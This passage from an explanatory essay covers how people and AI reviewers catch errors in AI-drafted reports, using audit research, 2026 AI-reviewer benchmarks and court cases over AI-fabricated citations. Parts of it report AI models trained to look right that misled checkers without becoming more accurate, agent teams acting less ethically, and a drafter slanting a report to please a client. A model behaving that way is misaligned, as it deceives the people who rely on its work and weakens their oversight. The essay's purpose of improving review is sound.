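Partial omissions may be especially easy to miss. Suppose the market-entry report mentions an import licence in an appendix but leaves it out of the costs and the recommendation. A partner who remembers seeing the word "licence" may think the report has dealt with it. No published figure shows how often people catch such omissions. Both *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found that AI reviewers also struggle with omissions.

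### When errors become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this effect in people who label images, for example to pick out abnormal blood cells. When few images contain such a cell, people say "no" more readily and miss a larger share of the cells that are there. Pooling several people's answers doesn't remove the effect, because they are all biased toward "no".

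If document reviewers behave the same way, a more accurate drafter makes its remaining errors harder to catch. This is an inference from visual search and labelling, and reviewing a report differs in important ways. For example, a person labelling cells judges quickly by appearance, while a partner can open the source. Lijo's AI reviewer also missed more errors when it expected few, but only because it looked up fewer figures.

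There is still a theoretical reason to expect the effect in anyone who judges claims by how they read. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such judgments, treats each claim as giving the reader some degree of suspicion. Suppose suspicion averages 0 for true claims and 2 for false ones, and varies around both averages with a standard deviation of 1. The reader queries every claim above some threshold. If a share *p* of the claims is false, and missing a false claim costs 20 times as much as querying a true one, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

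threshold = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / 20p).

As *p* falls, the threshold rises, because a given amount of suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm. For a report of 300 claims, the formula gives:

| False claims in the draft | Share the reader catches | False claims that escape | True claims queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92% | 2.4 | 74 |
| 9 | 78% | 2.0 | 31 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.3 | 11 |

The best drafter in the table makes a tenth as many errors as the worst, but about half as many get past the reader. The reader reads every claim in all three cases, but querying 74 true claims to catch three false ones would waste too much time. The numbers depend on the assumptions, and real readers may set their thresholds badly, especially since they don't know *p*.

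The effect shrinks when true and false claims are easier to tell apart. If comparing each claim with its source doubles the distance between the two averages from 2 to 4, the reviewer catches about 99% of the errors when there are 30 and about 95% when there are three. So as drafters become more accurate, reviewers should rely less on noticing claims that "look wrong" and will gain more from opening the sources.

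### Working papers as persuasion

Rich, Solomon and Trotman argued in 1997 that a working paper is also an attempt to persuade. The junior wants the reviewer's approval, and chooses what to record and how to frame it. For example, a junior may describe at length the tests that went smoothly and give one line to an invoice that nobody could find. Experienced reviewers learn to expect this and adjust for it.

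Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, looked for such behaviour among public-sector auditors. Seniors and managers believed that their own reviewers cared about quite different things, and they adapted the presentation and content of their workpapers to match. They were less aware of juniors doing the same for them. Reviewers may therefore discount for such tailoring less than the theory suggests, even after years of tailoring their own workpapers.

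A section that a junior rushed often looks rushed, with missing cross-references or a vague sentence where a number should be, so the reviewer has some clues about where to be suspicious. An AI can write equally polished prose about a figure it looked up and one it made up. The partner can therefore learn very little about how much care went into a claim from fluent prose, a confident tone, a wealth of detail or an assurance that the analysis is comprehensive. The partner can discount all of these by reading the claim-to-source table before the prose. Signs from outside the prose, such as a source that never appears in the agent's log, are better guides to where the errors may be.

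*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about literature reviews, where AI-written text with citations can be hard to tell from text that someone has checked. The researchers asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers, to spend about 15 minutes with a tool that drafts reviews and requires the user's approval at three points. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in AI summaries without additional checking at 4 or 5 out of 5, though the average was 3.02. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. These are ratings after a short trial, and the researchers did not measure whether participants let errors through.

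Training can also make AI answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested models trained to produce answers that people rate highly. The training made the models better at convincing people who had a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at getting the answer right. As a result, people accepted more wrong answers. Training that rewards answers that look right is enough to cause this, even if the model doesn't seek its grader's approval.

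Those models are long out of date, and the rates from that experiment shouldn't be applied to current ones. But later work shows that readers are still easy to reassure. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, a second AI's explanations led people to accept too many wrong answers.

An AI draft may also reach the reviewer before anyone has read it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that academic publishing assumes the author has checked the work and the reviewer is checking it a second time. They let groups of AI agents work on several scientific fields for a few weeks, and estimate that reviewing the results would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, so the work may well be good. But whoever reviews the rest will be its first human reader, and can't assume that an author has already removed the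 obvious mistakes.

### Remedies

A reviewer can form a view before reading the draft. The partner might spend 20 minutes writing down a rough range for the market size, the questions any market-entry report must answer, and the facts that would make entry a bad idea. Differences between these notes and the draft then show the partner where to look. The notes may be wrong, but the partner has to explain each difference before dismissing it.

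The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Islam and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool so that people must think for themselves before accepting its advice. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked it less than easier designs, so few reviewers may use it if a firm makes it optional. Hoffman similarly suggests that when audit reviewers learn of a drafter's feelings about a client, they should ask what judgment the drafter would probably have reached from the evidence in the working papers.

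The order matters because a reviewer who reads the draft first will tend to list the topics it covers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an AI checker built to avoid this problem. One model lists the important facts in a medical visit's transcript without seeing the note about the visit, and a second model then looks for each fact in the note. The software does not run if any of the note appears in the first model's instructions. A partner can follow the same order by listing the requirements in the customs authority's guidance before opening the chapter on regulation.

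Firms can also remove information that may bias the reviewer. Tan and Jamal's managers were no longer biased when the names were removed, and Frank and Hoffman's managers did better when they didn't know the senior's feelings. For an AI draft, a colleague could delete the model's statements about its confidence and thoroughness before the partner reads it. This takes almost no effort, but the sources and the list of assumptions should stay.

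The evidence on reperformance is mixed. In Asare and McDaniel's experiment, reviewers who redid more work found no more classification errors, but *From Process to Evidence* argues that redoing the work is the only way to find omissions. The two are consistent if the benefit depends on which part the reviewer redoes. Recalculating a growth rate from the drafter's own table will produce the same wrong answer if the table covers the wrong products. Searching for competitors without looking at the drafter's list could find a company that the draft leaves out. If time is limited, the partner should therefore redo some of the searches and choices of source before repeating the arithmetic, which a script can rerun.

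A checklist of what should be present is an obvious remedy for omissions, but just reminding reviewers to use one seems to achieve little. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at two studies, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed peer reviewers reminders to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders probably had little or no effect on how complete the reports were. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a trial of a more demanding approach, an additional review based on the reporting guidelines. The additional review may have improved the papers slightly, but the trial was not conclusive.

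It may help to write down, for every item on the checklist, the page where the report covers it, and to leave a blank where there is no such page, so that readers can see the omission. An earlier report by a person is a poor substitute for a checklist because it may have gaps of its own. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used AI to audit 98 reference notes by clinicians and found that every one differed materially from the transcript of the visit.

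A firm could try to counter the prevalence effect by making errors seem more common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that the share of positive cases people see while they work can differ from the true share. A colleague could plant five false claims in the market-entry report, tell the partner that some are there, and remove them all before delivery. The number the partner finds would also roughly show how well they are reading. But planted errors take time to prepare, one could end up in the client's copy, and the method has more support in labelling than in document review.

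Reviewers also get tired, which is a good reason to limit how long they read in one sitting. None of the experiments described here varied how long people read without a break, so they don't suggest a particular limit. A partner may well try to read 60 pages in one evening. Reading them in order would leave the recommendation, and perhaps the tariff it depends on, until last. The partner should check those claims first and leave the company histories for the next day.

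## Adding more reviewers, human or AI

A single careful reviewer misses many errors. How much adding a second helps depends on whether the second catches errors the first misses, and on whether either checks less carefully because the other is there.

### Why the tiers find different errors

Ramsay found in 1994 that audit managers caught more conceptual errors than seniors, while seniors caught more mechanical ones. One rank lower, seniors do better on conceptual errors and staff auditors on mechanical ones. A senior paired with a staff auditor did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. A second reviewer can therefore be useful without being better than the first, as long as the two notice different things.

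Practice may explain part of the difference. In *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality*, staff auditors who had prepared basic audit work before reviewing found more planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. Managers may not have traced an invoice for years, but they have seen many teams choose the wrong test.

In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) found that reviewers who looked for one kind of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. This counts against the usual advice that each rank should look only for the kind of error it finds best, which these strengths seem to support. In the experiment, 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of working papers, with half assigned to each approach. The specialised reviewers also took longer on average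 (Bamber and Ramsay, 2001, *Research Summary 13*). The combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than those of either rank alone, which supports having two tiers.

It is surprising that people with less to look for needed more time. Perhaps a reviewer told to ignore arithmetic still has to read the page, and must also decide what kind of problem each oddity is. A wrong figure may also be the first sign of a wrong method. All the participants came from one firm, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but these results do not support giving human reviewers narrower instructions.

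A second reviewer also has to know the industry. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, tested seniors and managers inside and outside the industries they specialised in. Within their specialism, seniors again found more mechanical errors and managers more conceptual ones, and each rank found errors the other had missed. Auditors working outside their specialism were not effective at finding errors.

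For the market-entry report, a colleague who has worked for a bicycle importer may therefore be a better second reviewer than another partner who hasn't. The colleague won't necessarily be quicker. *Do Audit Teams Affect Audit Production and Quality?* (Cahan, Che and colleagues, 2023) used one Big Four firm's records of the hours each team member worked and found that teams with more industry knowledge put in more effort. Those teams may have seen more that needed checking, or the firm may have assigned them to harder audits.

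### How much two reviewers catch together

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors in a draft. This is generous, since audit reviewers in experiments have rarely found more than half of the planted errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 60%.

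Most pairs will fall somewhere in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a draft has equal numbers of easy and hard errors, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall.

Reviewers may also become less careful. A senior may let a doubtful figure through because a manager will read the paper next, and the manager may assume the senior has checked it. If the share of errors each catches falls from 60% to 35%, the pair catches 1 − 0.65², or about 58%, slightly less than one alert reviewer would catch alone. Each would need to catch about 37% for the pair to match that reviewer.

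| Two reviewers | Each catches | Together they catch | Escaped errors out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 60% | 84% | 2.4 |
| Half the errors easy, half hard | 60% | 75% | 3.8 |
| Identical misses | 60% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Independent misses, but each relies on the other | 35% | 58% | 6.3 |

Nobody seems to have measured exactly this kind of slip in auditing, but Owhoso and colleagues measured something close to it. They compared real teams with "nominal" ones, made by pooling the errors found by a senior and a manager who had worked separately. Within their own industry, real teams found fewer mechanical errors than nominal teams but about as many conceptual errors. Outside it, they found fewer of both. Managers may have left the figures to the seniors, or the seniors' work may have influenced where the managers looked.

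Tiers can also fail at the same time because they share a deadline. *Audit Engagement Review* treats mistakes in published audit reports as a sign of weak review, since every tier had the chance to catch them. It finds that these mistakes are more likely under time pressure. Two reviewers whose errors would be independent if they had enough time may both skim the night before filing.

Reviewers' beliefs about the next tier of review may also matter. Fargher and colleagues found that these beliefs differ between seniors and managers. A senior who wrongly expects the manager to concentrate on the calculations has a reason to hurry through them.

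A firm can avoid some of this by having both reviewers list the errors they find before either sees the other's list. This takes more work than sequential review because the second reviewer can't skip what the first has settled. If the lists conflict, the two reviewers should check the source together. The partner shouldn't simply side with whoever sounds more confident, since Harding and colleagues found staff and senior auditors equally overconfident.

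### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Separate lists also make it possible to estimate how many errors remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found.

Suppose two colleagues, A and B, review a poor draft with 25 false claims. Each finds 15, and nine errors are on both lists. B found nine of A's 15, or 60%, so B's list probably covers about 60% of all the errors. The estimated total is therefore 15 × 15 / 9 = 25. The two lists contain 21 different errors, so about four remain.

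The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose they both find 12 of the same errors instead of nine. Together they have found only 18 different errors, and seven remain, but the formula gives a total of about 19, which would leave only one. Two similar reviewers will often agree, and a partner could easily take their agreement as a sign that the draft is nearly clean.

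The method also needs a fair number of errors. If the report has only three false claims, the reviewers might find just one or none in common, and the estimate would be useless. A firm can get a more useful estimate by combining results from many drafts.

### AI reviewers on planted errors

An AI can read a 60-page report in minutes, so a firm that can't spare a second partner can still use ten AI reviewers. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how much these reviewers find.

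For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The early errors were too easy for the models, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones, some made by deleting a sentence. Of the eleven systems in the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting did best, catching 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

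If the systems' misses had been independent, the chance that even one of the 100 errors would escape all eleven would have been under 2%. Seven escaped, and all seven were omissions. For example, one paper was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged the omission.

Litvak did not count false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 71 planted errors account for only a small part of them. The rest may have been false alarms or identified real faults in the original papers. Systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. The tests date from March to June 2026, so newer models may do better. However, a similar benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, covering papers in eight subject areas, also had a best result of about 72%.

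Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. To measure false alarms, they also gave each reviewer unaltered copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on these copies, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms.

The choice of model mattered more than anything else. With a one-sentence prompt to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 about 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 12%. Two small models trained specially on reviews caught under 3%. A firm that picks its AI reviewer without testing it could end up with one that catches almost no errors.

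Tools helped where they gave the model something it lacked. In astrophysics, the coding agent Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors when it had detailed instructions, because it wrote and ran its own checks. Misstated citations were much harder to catch. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47% of the misstated citations in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical lost this advantage on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models' training data already covered the literature. It may not cover the customs rules and trade statistics cited in a market-entry report as well, so an AI reviewer should have to open every source it checks.

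### AI reviewers compared with people

Tests with planted errors have known answers, but those errors may differ from the problems in real work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, instead had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the criticisms by three AI models correct, compared with 92% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer and 79% for the worst-rated. The AI models' correct criticisms were more often important than the human reviewers', but the models lost track of material spread over long papers and supplements and exaggerated small faults.

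About a quarter of the AIs' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human reviewer raised 26%. Adding one AI to a group of human reviewers therefore seems to add about as much variety as adding another person.

A second AI reviewer seems to add less than a second human reviewer. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and found that 21% of the pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AIs, and 3% when both were people. The AI reviews were about half as long, and shorter lists produce a higher share of matching pairs, but that would only about double the share, so it explains only part of the roughly sevenfold gap.

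This seems to conflict with Litvak's finding that pooling different systems helped a great deal. A likely explanation is that Kim and colleagues limited each AI to five criticisms per paper. Models may agree on the five most obvious problems but differ more on the next twenty.

### Omissions again

Omissions are the hardest errors for AI reviewers to catch. AbsenceBench, an earlier test of general language models, gave the models both the original document and a shortened copy. They were good at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 57% when they had to identify what was missing.

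*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight designs for an AI checker on 500 pairs of medical notes. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single planted error. The designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several runs changed how readily the checkers flagged notes, but did not make them usefully better at telling flawed notes from complete ones.

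Breaking the question into parts did help. "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" gives a model a specific fact to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. When one model listed the facts from the visit and then looked for each of them in the note, it flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. A more cautious version, with separate steps, flagged 25% and under 3%. Both versions still missed most of the omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

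The physicians tested by Biro and colleagues were no worse at catching omissions than factual errors, so difficulty noticing omissions may be mainly a weakness of AI reviewers. That is one reason to keep a person responsible for checking what is missing.

### A reviewer built on the drafter's model

If the same AI model drafts and reviews a report, its mistakes in the review are unlikely to be independent of its mistakes in the draft. A model that wrongly applies a licence exemption to electric bicycles may make that error in the draft and then accept it in the review. Starting a new session keeps the reviewer from seeing the reasoning behind the draft, but it doesn't change the model's training. The Gradient Institute lists two related risks in its work on multi-agent systems. Agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs, and agents can conform to one another and reinforce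 errors instead of evaluating them independently.

Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, but doesn't remove it, as the seven errors that escaped all of Litvak's systems show. A firm can measure how much overlap it has:

1. Collect errors that the drafting model made in earlier reports, from drafts that people checked in full.
2. Give the uncorrected drafts to each candidate reviewer, without the drafter's notes or the corrections.
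3. Record which errors each reviewer misses, and count the errors that any two of them both miss.

Suppose the firm has 50 such errors. A human reviewer misses 20 and an AI reviewer misses 22. If their misses were independent, about nine errors would get past both (20 × 22 / 50). If 18 get past both, the AI catches only two of the errors the person missed, even though it catches 28 of the 50 by itself. An AI that misses 30 errors would help more if only eight of them were among the person's 20, because it would catch the other 12.

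Planted errors are less suitable for comparing a drafter with a reviewer that runs on the same model, because someone else made them up and the model may have no particular tendency to believe them. Errors from old drafts are also imperfect, because the firm knows only about the ones that people eventually found, so the true overlap may be larger.

### Agents that check other agents

AI laboratories have begun to run large groups of agents that check one another's work with little human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, in a structure much like an audit team's, and a grader checked what the agents submitted. For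 safety, a classifier also checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards.

The lead didn't have to judge whether a helper's proof was sound, because a faulty proof fails in Lean however well its author explains it. Anthropic had also supplied the 60 statements to prove and the definitions behind them, which matters because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether its statement is the one somebody wanted proved. The market-entry report has no such checker. A program can recalculate the sales forecast but can't determine whether the market will support a third supplier.

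Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent ran a different random sample of the tests, so that together they covered them all. The agents got stuck when the remaining work no longer split into separate tests. A firm could divide a report in the same way, with ten AI reviewers checking 30 claims each. Every claim would be checked, but by only one reviewer, so nobody would catch an error that reviewer missed. Having several different models check the 40 most important claims would be a better use of the extra runs.

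According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with one another as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This favours giving an AI reviewer a narrow exchange, in which it receives the claim and the source and returns a verdict with the supporting passage. A hierarchy alone doesn't make agents good reviewers, and a long discussion between reviewer and drafter gives each more chances to persuade the other.

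A team of agents may also have worse judgment than its members. Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators tested AI teams in twelve scenarios, ten of them in a simulated consultancy. The teams did better on their business goals than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a commentary on the study, reports that organising the team as a hierarchy, a flat group or a hub made little difference. If a consultancy's AI drafter slants a report to please the client, an AI manager may not object.

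Thomson Reuters describes a workshop paper from NTT Research and Harvard which suggests that using too many agents on a task can worsen the results, and that the make-up of the group matters as well as its size. Litvak's reruns suggest the same about review.

### Dividing the work

For the market-entry report, the evidence supports starting with ordinary software, which can rerun the calculations and confirm that every cited document appears in the agent's log. An AI reviewer from a different model family than the drafter must then open the source for each claim and compare the two. Before seeing the report, another AI lists the facts and requirements in the client's questions and the customs guidance, then checks the report for each item.

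A person who knows the industry reviews the whole report for anything that looks wrong, paying particular attention to the market definition, the inferences and what is missing. To keep this review independent, they write down their own findings before opening the AI's list. The partner then settles the disagreements and reads the claims that the recommendation depends on. If only the partner is available, they have to do both jobs and should still leave the AI's list until last.

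This gives the AIs narrow jobs and the people broad ones. Bamber and Ramsay found that narrow jobs made human reviewers worse, but that is compatible with giving them to AIs. A firm can run an AI again for each job at little cost, and a narrow question gives the model something definite to look up, whereas a person reads the report once or twice and misses whatever the instructions say to ignore. Narrow jobs don't always help AIs, though. On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical, with its separate modules, did no better than GPT-5.5 working alone.

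### The time that false alarms take

For now, a person usually has to assess each problem that an AI reviewer flags. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, 908 of which a second scientist also rated. That is about seven minutes per rating, including the time they took to get to know the papers. At that rate, sorting the 512 comments from Litvak's best system would take about 60 hours, or six hours per paper.

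For the market-entry report, suppose an AI reviewer catches 71% of the three false claims, and the partner spends seven minutes on each alarm. The time then depends almost entirely on how often the AI queries true claims:

| Share of true claims queried | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Time to sort them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 3 | 36 minutes |
| 3% | 2 | 9 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 10% | 2 | 30 | 3 hours 43 minutes |

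Even in the last row, checking takes far less time than the 12 hours needed to check every claim with a good claim-to-source table. But about 14 out of 15 alarms there are false, and a partner who has just dismissed 20 in a row may dismiss the one about the import tariff too. The scientists had an easier task because most of the criticisms they read were correct. Research papers usually have plenty of weaknesses, while a draft with three false claims in 300 gives an AI reviewer few chances to make a correct criticism.

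More AI reviewers catch more errors, but they also raise more false alarms. If three reviewers each query a different 3% of the true claims, the partner has about 27 false alarms to sort, which takes more than three hours, and at most one more real error to find.

Another AI can filter the possible errors before a person checks them, though it may discard real ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI to search 565 AI-written medical notes and got 13,678 possible errors. They dropped the less important ones and gave the remaining 5,898 to a panel of two models, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. The panel kept 618. At seven minutes each, a person would need about 1,600 hours to check the original list and 72 hours to check the final one.

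The candidate failures that the panel accepted were nearly all real. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of a sample of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the physician also reviewed nine candidates that the panel had rated important yet rejected, and judged all nine to be real failures.

The wording of the instructions made far more difference than the number of models. On a sample of the candidates, the strict instruction kept 9.3% and a lenient one kept 79.0%, while adding the second model and a tiebreaker changed the share kept by about one percentage point. The partner can therefore set the strictness according to how much harm an error would do. A strict filter suits founding dates, but a lenient one is better for the 40 claims that could change the recommendation, because a wrong tariff would do more harm than an extra hour spent on false alarms.

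## Signing off, and how approval becomes a formality

After dealing with the last of the alarms, the partner signs off the market-entry report and the firm sends it to the client. The signature records who answers for the report's 300 claims. It doesn't make any of them more likely to be true, but a person who has to answer for a report has a reason to read it first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

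Signing takes a few seconds whether the partner has spent 12 hours on the report or none, and the client can't tell which.

### What the signer takes on

An audit partner remains responsible for the whole audit, however much supervision they delegate. In the United States, the firm signs the audit report, and a separate public filing names the partner.

The main rule for American lawyers is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires at least one lawyer to sign every motion or brief. By filing it, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the arguments (or that a serious case exists for changing it) and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A lawyer who checked properly and still made a mistake may not have broken the rule, but it is hard to call an inquiry reasonable if the lawyer never opened the cited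 cases.

The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, also require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their subordinates follow the rules. Supervisors are responsible for a subordinate's violation if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

Courts can also scrutinize the signer's firm. *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a Delaware judge who noted that a firm can be jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees. The judge ordered both the lawyer and the firm to explain under oath how they had used AI and what written policies the firm had at the time.

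Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11. A consulting partner's approval has whatever force the contract and the firm's reputation give it.

### Court filings that passed review

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York law firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion with invented citations and misquoted authorities. The firm already had most of the safeguards that a reviewer would recommend. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. The trainers told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and firm policy required them to verify AI output independently. The firm also had a review process, which it is now considering strengthening.

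Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. There were around three dozen, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, although the firm that filed the motion described some as clerical and unrelated to AI. Either nobody did the verification the policy required, or whoever did it missed the errors. The partner who wrote to the judge took responsibility for missing them.

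Earlier in the year, Boies Schiller's lawyers had themselves failed to catch invented material in a joint filing against Amazon, after a lawyer at another firm used AI on it. The people and pressures were probably different, but the contrast makes sense, because finding a false citation in an opponent's motion gives a lawyer an advantage, while finding one in their own side's draft means more work before a deadline.

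In the California appeal *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a misunderstanding between a lawyer and a paralegal left quotations in a brief unchecked, according to the court's July 2026 ruling, as quoted in the magazine Reason. The lawyer's office required staff to verify all AI output against primary sources, and the paralegal had verified every source in an earlier draft. The lawyer then used AI during breaks in another trial to add quotations, and asked the paralegal to check them. After a brief exchange, the paralegal thought the lawyer had already checked them. Some of the quotations were fictitious, and the opposing side reported the problem in a motion for sanctions.

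The court held that the plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had checked everything. State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing it, and this lawyer had apparently never planned to read the cases he was adding. The judges also thought he should have been suspicious, because the quotations stated exactly the point he wanted to make, yet he had not found them when he researched the same question for the trial court. He took more than three months to withdraw them after learning of the problem, and the court ordered him to pay $1,500.

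The paralegal checked only the text that existed at the time. An approval should therefore identify the exact version it covers, and any later change should cancel the approval for the affected passages.

In a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer signed a brief that he said he had received at the last minute. He was working with two other lawyers as local counsel, the locally admitted lawyer whom lawyers from other states usually need to join them in a case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he took responsibility for the brief's errors. The court itself had found the AI-generated authorities. The magistrate judge ruled that all three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. The leniency may be fair to local counsel, but a reviewer who first sees a brief minutes before the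 deadline offers a client or judge almost no protection.

Even a known error can get through a second time. Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He corrected it only by removing the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases, as anyone who opened them would have seen. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm.

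### Consulting reports

In July 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on a system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. An outside academic found errors in the report. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Because Deloitte already had a process that its people did not follow, adding another rule would not have fixed the problem by itself.

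KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said KPMG's descriptions of their use of AI were wrong. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, had identified the inaccuracies and attributed them to AI. KPMG said it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources, and began an investigation.

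The Next Web's explanation is that organisations like KPMG skip verification. That may well be true, but a partner could also have read the whole KPMG report attentively and approved it, because a false account of how UBS uses AI reads just like a true one. Emailing each organisation the report described would have been a better check than reading it again. The report was public for about eight months before KPMG withdrew it.

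The same article describes two other withdrawals, both over references. EY took down a report on loyalty programmes that appeared to contain fake footnotes. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after checkers found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were invented. A reviewer who looked up ten of the 67 at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six. Looking up all 67, at a minute each, would have taken just over an hour.

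### What the cases leave out

Someone outside the firm found the error in each case where the finder is known. But journalists don't hear about it when a senior associate deletes a false citation before filing, so known failures can't show how often review works.

They also leave out many failures. In a 2025 case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight places in a signed motion where the cited authorities did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The opposing lawyers flagged only one in their response. If the judge had not read the motion so closely, the record would show only that one bad quotation. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one of the two lawyers had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a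 local lawyers' group.

Judges have started to expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. According to the ABA Journal, courts have rebuked lawyers for failing to spot or report fake citations in their opponents' filings, and in at least two cases have refused them fees or other relief. The number of known fake citations may therefore rise even if lawyers make no more errors than before.

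Suppose a search of court records finds 500 filings with AI errors. If lawyers used AI on 50,000 filings and outsiders notice half of the bad ones, then 1,000 filings were bad, or 2%. If lawyers used it on 5 million filings and outsiders notice one bad filing in ten, then 5,000 were bad, or 0.1%. The 500 known cases are consistent with either rate.

The known cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show that a cited court decision doesn't exist. Showing that a consultant left out the best argument against a recommendation takes much longer, and few outsiders will try.

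### Deadlines and inspections

Auditing offers better evidence because researchers can start from a list of audits and look for errors in all of them. *Audit Engagement Review* examined 1,875 published audit reports. About 8% contained an error, even though one audit partner described the report as one of the things they review most carefully. Errors such as missing required wording appeared in 5.6% of the reports, typing or grammar mistakes appeared in 2.9%, and one report lacked the audit firm's signature.

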